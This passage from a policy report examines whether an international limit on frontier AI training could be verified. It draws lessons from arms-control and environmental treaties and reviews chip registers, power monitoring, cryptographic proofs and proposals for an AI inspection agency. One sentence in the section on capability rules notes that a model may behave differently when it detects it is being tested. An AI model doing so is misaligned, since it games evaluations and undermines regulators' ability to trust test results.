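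More recent studies focus less on reaching a single verdict. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, treat evaluation as a political process through which a treaty's members learn and hold one another to account. On this view, oversight may work slowly, by improving the next version of the rules, as the ozone panels did. Comparing countries before and after they sign would miss much of this effect.

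### Three attempts to control weapons of mass destruction

#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented a UN commission with the American plan for an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Checking compliance would have been fairly simple in principle, because any national plant doing such work would have violated the plan, whatever its stated purpose. Baruch also insisted that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

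The Baruch Plan's timing gave the United States an advantage. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits and admit foreign inspectors, and if the scheme collapsed halfway, the Americans would still know how to build a bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all bombs first and working out controls afterwards. That would have left the Americans disarmed with no way to check on Moscow. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949.

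A different order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan, since Stalin already had a bomb project and good spies. Researchers whose work Hatz reviews also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. Still, the plan's failure complicates the finding about enforcement, because Hoffman and colleagues could study only treaties that came into being. The plan had about the strongest enforcement clause anyone has proposed, and the clause was one of Moscow's objections. If tough clauses improve the treaties that are adopted but prevent others from being adopted, a sample of existing treaties will make the clauses look more beneficial than they are.

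#### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had the opposite design, with no inspections. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little of the United States.

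The Soviet Union then expanded its own programme, partly under cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did President Yeltsin admit that the military was responsible. The US government had suspected the plant almost from the start, but it never resumed making biological weapons in response. That was surely wise, but it also meant that the Soviet government faced very few consequences for cheating. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that the Americans had stopped. Inspectors might have eased that suspicion.

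Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why members have never agreed on verification: private companies as well as governments do the research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three reasons also apply to AI. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, members would probably find it difficult to agree on new obligations now.

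#### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Two of those obstacles, private industry and peaceful uses, also stood in the way of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. The treaty still provided for inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and visit commercial chemical plants as well as arsenals, under procedures that protect trade secrets. Many chemical companies supported the treaty, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. So commercial secrecy alone doesn't explain why the biological treaty has no inspectors.

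The difference in scale probably helps to explain why the chemical weapons treaty has an inspection system and the biological weapons treaty does not. A chemical arsenal weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes, whereas a laboratory can regrow a weapon's worth of bacteria from a vial. Frontier AI resembles both. A large training run needs a building full of chips, but the finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

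By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, under inspection. This is a large achievement, though it came eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. It is weaker evidence that states will give up something they value, because modern armies can protect their troops against gas, and the US Congress had in 1985 ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, eight years before the treaty was signed.

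Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some back, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the limited response. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia protected its ally from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and imposed sanctions. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

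Members of the OPCW have the legal right to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, which can begin within 12 hours of notification, but none has ever done so. Governments seem reluctant to make the accusation, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, or because they expect to be inspected in return. Members of an AI agency might also leave similar rights unused.

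Wasil still expects such agreements to produce decades of fairly good compliance, with periods of friction. He thinks an AI agreement could succeed by lasting long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems. That requires less than permanent compliance, though a single period of poor compliance might defeat a cap on training.

### Weapons that states would miss

Even among arms treaties, few provide for inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in the rest of arms control since 1945. Those two are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-collapsed treaty that limited tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe. Advocates of an inspected limit on AI are therefore drawing most of their precedents from a single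 technology.

Scharre and Lamberth guard against the selection problem by studying failures alongside successes. States have so far kept a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Before the Second World War, they agreed that submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety, but that rule collapsed in wartime because a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its main protection. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a weapon's military value is the most important factor in whether states want to control it. They add that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, though they think it too simple to say that states never restrain a useful one.

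By this standard, a broad limit on AI has poor prospects. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which they say is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Scharre and Lamberth themselves think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible and see more hope for rules on particular uses.

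### Four technologies that people compare with AI

Weapons may be the wrong comparison for a technology that companies develop mainly to sell. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, so they are not a random sample, but they include failures. The table combines Vermeer's ratings of each technology with the outcomes he describes.

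| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weapons spread far more slowly than governments had feared |
| Internet | No, at the start | Less and less | Yes | Private bodies set the standards by consensus |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No | American export controls failed |
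| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes | A pause in the 1970s held, but a later norm against editing embryos did not |

Encryption is the cautionary precedent. American officials classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until around the end of the 1990s. Determined foreigners got it anyway, because it consists of mathematics and software, and American companies lost sales. Some products included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, which left security holes long after the controls ended. Vermeer warns governments against relying on control of things people can copy, including AI model weights.

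Efforts to restrain genetic engineering include one success and one failure. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers everywhere observed it. The next year about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. In 2015 scientists asked for a similar pause in altering the DNA of human embryos. Three years later a Chinese researcher announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Vermeer attributes the earlier success to a small community that agreed on the risk and kept to technical questions of safety. Ethics dominated the later debate, and more people had a stake in it. He notes that an open letter in 2023 asked for a pause in AI research, and that even many of its signatories ignored it.

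Vermeer recommends borrowing from nuclear governance only if AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he thinks genetic engineering is the better model. Frontier AI seems to move from the first category to the second as it ages. The newest systems usually need scarce chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed to match them. A treaty built on the nuclear model might therefore work for a few years at a time and need constant revision.

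### When an analogy is sound

An analogy supports a prediction only if the new case shares a feature that helped produce the old result. For instance, few companies made CFCs and few train frontier AI, but this similarity supports optimism about an AI treaty only if the small number of companies helped the ozone treaty work.

It is hard to tell from one case which feature explains the outcome. Hatz's review mentions this "n=1 problem" in discussing the early attempts at nuclear control, since nobody can rerun 1946 with a different order of disarmament. Comparing cases helps but seldom settles the matter. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale, while the chemical weapons treaty had inspectors and most members kept it. Inspectors may deserve only part of the credit for that difference, because the chemical weapons treaty also came after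 the Cold War, when the largest owners of the weapons no longer wanted them.

How close an analogy must be depends on what it is meant to prove. The Chemical Weapons Convention refutes the claim that private industry will never admit foreign inspectors, however little chemicals resemble AI. But it doesn't show that inspectors in a data centre would find what they were looking for.

Research on other kinds of agreement points to some of the same conditions. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a survey of one journal's articles, describes a distinction between "benign" problems, in which governments want the same thing, and "malign" ones, in which their interests conflict. Hoffman and John-Arne Røttingen proposed in 2015 that a global health treaty needs incentives that suit its members, institutions that promote compliance or penalise violations,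 and well-funded groups that press for action. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses their list to explain the failure of a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after the code was adopted, most interviewees in four rich countries said it had not significantly changed policy.

The conditions below recur in the successes and are often missing from the failures. They come from about a dozen mostly famous cases, and with so many conditions and so few cases, it is easy to explain any outcome after the fact. They are more useful for finding a proposal's weak points than for estimating its chances of success. The ozone treaty met nearly all of them, which is one reason to doubt that it is typical.

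| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not | What to ask about a limit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every indispensable state expects to do better inside the agreement than outside | The ozone treaty, with its aid and trade restrictions | The Baruch Plan, for the Soviet Union | Would Washington and Beijing both prefer the limit to a race? |
| States can manage without what they give up | Chemical weapons, for modern armies | Surprise attacks by submarines | How much growth or military power would the limit cost? |
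| The forbidden thing is easy to tell from the permitted one | Lasers designed to blind | Biological research, where the purpose decides | Is there a measure that better algorithms won't soon make useless? |
| Others can discover cheating before it pays off | Diversion of declared nuclear material, in most cases | The Soviet biological programme | Is detection faster than the lead a cheat could gain? |
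| A violator loses something and cannot veto the loss | Trade restrictions in the ozone treaty | Syria, under Russian protection | What could other states withhold from a great power? |
| Nobody has to take a large risk first | The ozone treaty, which waited for enough members | The Baruch Plan | In what order would states open their data centres and accept limits? |
| Only a few states have to agree | START I | The Kyoto Protocol | Could two countries begin, and how soon would others matter? |
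| Powerful companies gain from the agreement, or at least accept it | CFC makers with substitutes to sell | Methyl bromide, for American farmers | Would the leading AI companies support the limit? |

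## Whether compliance with a limit on AI can be checked

Most plans for checking a limit on AI involve tracking chips. Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data, and a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it across a border, but a chip comes from a known factory and can only be in one place at a time. Training a frontier model has also required a large building full of chips, which uses a lot of electricity.

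Very few companies can make these chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. TSMC and ASML are the best-known examples. By comparison, each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen advanced chip plants in 2023, so a small inspectorate could in principle count nearly every new AI chip in the world.

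This concentration may not last. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and the assessments that Ansari reviews range from "generations behind" in key segments to near parity with recent Western designs. Chinese self-sufficiency would weaken the threat of a chip embargo, but it would matter less for checking compliance, because if China joined an agreement, inspectors would need access to some Chinese factories as well, and the total number of factories would still be small.

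### One check from start to finish

If the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, each would start by declaring its data centres and the AI chips in them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, calls such a declaration a hardware inventory report and models it on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. Krawec rates these reports as hard to introduce now because no central body exists that could demand them and keep them confidential.

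Inspectors then compare the declaration with a register of chips. The factory gives each chip a unique ID, and its owners report when they install, sell or scrap it. If factory records show that 1,000,000 chips went to a country, its government reports 15,000 as scrapped or resold, and its declared data centres hold 981,000, 4,000 chips are unaccounted for. Clerical errors may explain some of the gap.

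Inspectors can also check remotely that chips are near their registered locations. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing methods like this on American export controls before a treaty depends on them.

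Inspectors visiting a data centre that has declared 50,000 H100s don't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips were missing or didn't match the register, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time.

The inspectors now know how many chips there are, but they also need to know what the chips were used for. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ useful operations, which is more than the cap allows for one model. Suppose the operator reports using 30% of this for several training runs and 70% for inference (running finished models for customers). If the report is false, up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ of the operations reported as inference could have been forbidden training.

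An inspector can test the report by repeating some of the work. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. The inspector picks two successive snapshots at random, repeats the declared training steps from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. For inference, the inspector reruns a sample of customers' requests and checks whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. Both tests can confirm that the chips did what the operator declared, but it is harder to show that they did nothing else.

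*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no access to the computation. Kimpson used a sensor on an AI chip's power supply to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models or ran them. A program that had learned only the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

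The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 50,000 monitored chips would set off nearly 6,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for large groups of chips that start training together, as a big run requires. The method also has to learn from a recording of permitted work, so somebody would have to supervise the recording to make sure it was genuine.

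Finally, the inspectors would reach a finding by comparing information from the register, the visit, the logs and the power readings. Krawec credits much of the IAEA's success to this kind of comparison. Suppose everything agrees except that the data centre used more electricity than its logs can explain. The operator may have an innocent reason, such as failed jobs that nobody logged. If not, the inspectors return, and if they still can't resolve the discrepancy, they report it to the parties. Such a report would seldom prove a violation, and a clean report would mean only that the inspectors had found nothing inconsistent with the declaration.

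### Chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors can check declared sites carefully and still miss important undeclared ones, as happened with Iraq's nuclear programme. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, though it searched just for large sites.

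Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, sites increasingly resemble ordinary buildings. If a government does try to hide its chips, they think outsiders can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. These estimates come from public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

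A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under ten months. To break this cap in secret, a state would therefore have to hide a fairly large site for most of a year and rely on its staff not to talk. Secret runs should also become harder over time if all new chips are registered, because the undeclared ones will break down or become obsolete.

### What is ready

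Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The steps in the example fit these categories fairly well. Declarations, audits and inspectors' visits are oversight. Repeating a stretch of training is closer to proof, because the results would be unlikely to match a false record. The chip register, location servers and power sensors are infrastructure, which somebody has to build and install before the check can begin. Shih and colleagues add that the methods vary in maturity.

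Hardware checks are the most mature way to verify a limit on AI. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods and finds that governments could use physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and power monitoring now. A chip register and location checks would take some engineering but no new science. Software can already distinguish AI training from other work with about 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who doesn't. A treaty would most need methods that give stronger evidence, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, but these still need research. Ansari also notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical means of checking the figures.

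Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate types of agreement instead of tools. They deliberately assume difficult conditions: algorithms improve quickly, developers can spread training across many small data centres, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
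|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

A cap on training falls under the rules for data centres, so Harack and colleagues think states could not verify it today but could within a few years. Ansari is less hopeful about timing, at least for meters inside chips. He cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. The forecasts differ partly because Harack and colleagues' scheme relies on separate verification devices in data centres, which don't require a new generation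 of chips.

Engineers have begun to build prototype verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes the company's own pilot, which repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo makes this equipment, so its optimism should be discounted somewhat, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 50,000 chips. The field is also small. A workshop on the subject in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

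Governments could check a complete halt to training without any of these inventions. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres run again. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat a shutdown as the reliable last resort. But a shutdown would end the services that customers pay for, and few governments would accept that except in an emergency. Verification tools matter mainly because they would allow a limit with far less disruption to those services.

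*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) discusses an intermediate option, inference-only verification, in which data centres would stay open and inspectors would check that the chips ran only permitted, finished models. This could support a global pause on training. Checking that training stays within a cap is harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui thinks inference-only checks are worth developing but warns against putting all or most of the effort into them, because if nothing else were ready, governments could choose only between an unverified cap and no training at all.

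### Proving enough without revealing too much

Governments may all reject a check even if it works. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions, and the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had some reason to suspect that inspections would be used against it, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

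The trade-off may be worse for AI than for nuclear material. An inspector can weigh plutonium without taking any, but one with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could copy the model. A data centre may also hold trade secrets, customers' data and military projects. Exempting military data centres from an agreement would leave an obvious place to cheat, but including them would require each side to let its main rival see inside. This is the difficulty behind the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe described in the RAND collection.

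Several technical proposals are meant to reduce how much an inspector has to see. Amodo suggests the parties agree on a few narrow claims, for example that certain chips are doing only inference, or that a company is running a particular model that has passed agreed tests. Inspectors would learn whether each claim was true without seeing the weights or the training data. Belfield describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing.

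Cryptography could supply more detailed evidence. Before an inspection, a developer records a short digital fingerprint of its private training logs. If the developer later changed even one entry, the fingerprint would no longer match. The developer then runs an agreed program on the logs, for example to add up the compute used, and the inspector receives the result and evidence that the right program ran on the right logs. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that such techniques would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. But a fingerprint can't show that the original logs were true, so inspectors would still need to compare them with evidence from the chips.

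The purest mathematical versions of these proofs are too slow for large training runs. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both governments have checked in advance and trust. Each side could send encrypted material there for examination, and the other side would receive only the result.

Using devices to verify compliance would require each side to trust the equipment instead of the inspector. Chinese officials would worry that an American device was also sending secrets to Washington, while American officials would worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with it. One partial solution is to make more devices than the agreement requires and let each side pick some at random to take apart. Ansari adds that the equipment needn't be tamper-proof, since it may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as with the IAEA's seals.

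These methods seem better suited to protecting commercial secrets than military ones. A company may not mind if a rival learns only that its largest run stayed under the cap, but an army may object to revealing how much computing it does, or to having a foreign device in the building. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, which would help if governments planned for it before building.

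Researchers in both the US and China want to work on verification. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for it. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Software that needs less compute each year

Critics often object that AI is software and can't be counted like uranium. They are right about finished models, which are as easy to copy as the encryption software that American export controls failed to contain. A cap on training avoids part of this problem because it applies before the model exists, when the developer still needs a building full of chips. The cap doesn't help with a model that has already been released or stolen, although running many copies at once also takes a lot of chips.

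A more serious problem is that developers need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the compute required for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ two years later (10²⁶ ÷ 6²). The table assumes that developers keep using H100s, at about one kilowatt each, and the sites would be even smaller with newer chips.

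| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for a three-month run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 30 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | 5 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 830 | 0.8 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 140 | 0.14 MW |

After about seven months, the run would fit in a site under 10 megawatts, too small for satellites to spot reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. So within three years inspectors might have to consider roughly ten times as many sites, or more. The sixfold yearly gain is an estimate, but a slower rate would only delay the problem. At threefold a year, the fall that takes two years in the table would take a little over three.

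Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that a fixed threshold at that level is already out of date. Developers are also learning to train models across several sites. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. It isn't clear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models. Belfield's warning about better algorithms extends to distributed training.

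#### Lowering the threshold

An agreement could lower its threshold as algorithms improve, and some proposals already start low. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor it from 10²². Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review set the prohibition at 10²⁷.

But the lower the cap, the less hardware a cheater needs to gain an advantage. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to match a legal run of 10²⁶ operations, and everyone else would have advanced further by then. If the cap were 10²⁴, the same site could match the largest legal run in 29 days and then pull ahead. A cap low enough to keep everyone from having a dangerous model may therefore bring back the temptation to cheat, because a fairly small violation could produce a decisive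 lead.

Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the threshold falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can still follow a new chip from the factory and monitor it in a declared data centre, though this costs more as the number of sites grows. This is a strong reason to start the register early, while a dangerous run still needs a large building and relatively few chips have gone missing.

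#### Limiting capabilities instead

Governments could base rules on what a model can do instead of how much compute went into it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a list of approved models. A company could use a model, even internally, only after it had passed standard tests, which regulators could update as the technology changed. Such a rule would cover a dangerous model trained with very little compute.

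Inspectors enforcing a rule on AI capabilities can test only the models they know about, so they would still have to monitor chips to find out whether a company was running an unapproved one. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The rule would take effect after training, when a dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. Capability rules would work better alongside checks on chips than as a replacement for them.

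#### Limiting total compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log all its chip-hours and say what each job was for. In the paper's illustration, pacing reduces capabilities research from 66% of the company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers under pacing. The limit would apply whether the company trained one large model or fifty small ones, so it avoids the main weakness of a threshold for single training runs. It would also cover the experiments through which researchers find more efficient algorithms.

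Inspectors would have to decide which research counts as work on capabilities, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe such work as something else. Dean and Larsen don't think basic logs are robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors.

A one-off cut might not achieve much by itself. Cutting the share from 66% to 20% would divide the compute for capabilities research by 3.3, and if algorithms improve sixfold a year, they would make up for that in eight months. The proposal works only if the cut also slows the discovery of better algorithms. It probably would somewhat, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Nobody has measured the size of this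 effect.

Efficiency gains most weaken an agreement that tries to stop anyone from ever reaching a fixed level of capability. They do less to weaken one that only tries to slow development. A hidden site with one thirty-sixth of the compute of a leading company's data centre should reach the same capability about two years later if both use equally good algorithms. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres could therefore slow the frontier for a time, even if they missed many smaller ones. But they would have to delay the leaders by less than those two years, or the hidden site would overtake them.

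## Proposals for an international AI agency with inspectors

Somebody would have to keep the chip register, employ the inspectors and decide how to respond to their findings. In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body for this in *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards and restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. They also suggested that a new organisation might back a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, an early version of pacing. Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency that summer.

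Altman has since been less consistent. In May 2025 he told a US Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he again said that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, with the ability to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The two statements are compatible if the agency coordinates governments without licensing companies, but such an agency would be weaker than the one OpenAI described in 2023.

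Guterres couldn't create an agency himself, because only the UN's member states can do that, but he appointed 39 experts to advise on the subject. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the American think tank the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the experts already assumed in their first report that there would be several institutions. In their final report, in September 2024, the experts did not recommend an agency for the time being, but said that governments might need one with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly has instead approved a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has inspectors.

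### Four jobs under one name

People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" may have different jobs in mind. An agency could set standards, such as the tests a model must pass before release. It could inspect companies and data centres to check that they comply. It could share benefits, for example by giving poorer countries computing power or access to models. It could also respond to incidents by collecting reports and warning other governments. A government might welcome some of these and refuse others, since setting standards mostly takes expertise, while inspectors have to enter buildings that hold a country's commercial and military secrets.

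OpenAI's proposal combined standards and inspection with the power to restrict what a project does, which the IAEA lacks. It left out the sharing of benefits, which is half of the IAEA's mandate. Belfield would give an AI agency the same dual mandate, to promote frontier AI as well as make it secure. This should attract members, but it might also make the agency reluctant to enforce a cap. The United States split up its Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because critics doubted that one body could both promote nuclear power and regulate it.

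Incident response gets the least attention in these proposals. It may be the easiest job for an agency to start with, since it needs little more than a duty to report incidents and an office staffed around the clock.

### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's plan begins with national regulators. Companies would have to notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Governments would test the finished model and could delay its release. The need to make these national systems match would lead to the international agency.

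In 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. Belfield expects the institutes to test the same models, compare results and settle on common methods, which would become the first international standards. The regular AI summits would turn the standards into commitments, preferably with a permanent secretariat so that work didn't lapse whenever the host changed. Monitoring would start with what anyone can check, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it promised. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the last stage, visiting just the largest sites and opening randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring.

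Each step is small, so the plan is easy to begin, but governments can stop at any step. The institutes have run joint tests, so the first stages are partly complete. In 2025, however, the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and governments still haven't agreed on binding common standards.

The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's inspections. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy chips again. Belfield estimates that the agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so it would hardly affect ordinary trade. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register.

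A state couldn't escape for long by stockpiling chips, because they soon become outdated. If a new generation arrives every two years and does twice as much work as the last, a state that lost access for four years would need four times as many chips to keep up. That would hold the state back from the frontier, but it could still reach today's level of capability because better algorithms would let its old chips do more.

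The plan depends on exporters withholding chips for this purpose and no other. Belfield expected American export controls to last because both parties in Washington supported them. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A country that can buy chips has less reason to accept inspectors.

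Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China, because the United States and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to the chip controls, and Western countries fear espionage. He argues that the agreement would still be better for China than a complete embargo, because it would offer a way to get chips. Washington would then have to prefer a China with inspectors and advanced chips to a China with neither. This would be a large change of policy, since the existing controls have been meant to keep China behind.

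### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would inspect governments and certify countries whose regulators make AI companies meet minimum international standards. National officials would deal with the companies, so foreigners would seldom see a company's secrets.

Finance and aviation already work somewhat like this. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that don't meet them. It can't fine anyone, but banks become wary of customers from a listed country. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, included Israel, whose parliament passed a law against money laundering within two months. Israel then created the authority that Wagman later ran, and came off the list in 2002. In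 aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards, and individual countries penalise other countries that don't meet them. The United States decided in 2021 that Mexico's aviation regulator didn't meet the standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023.

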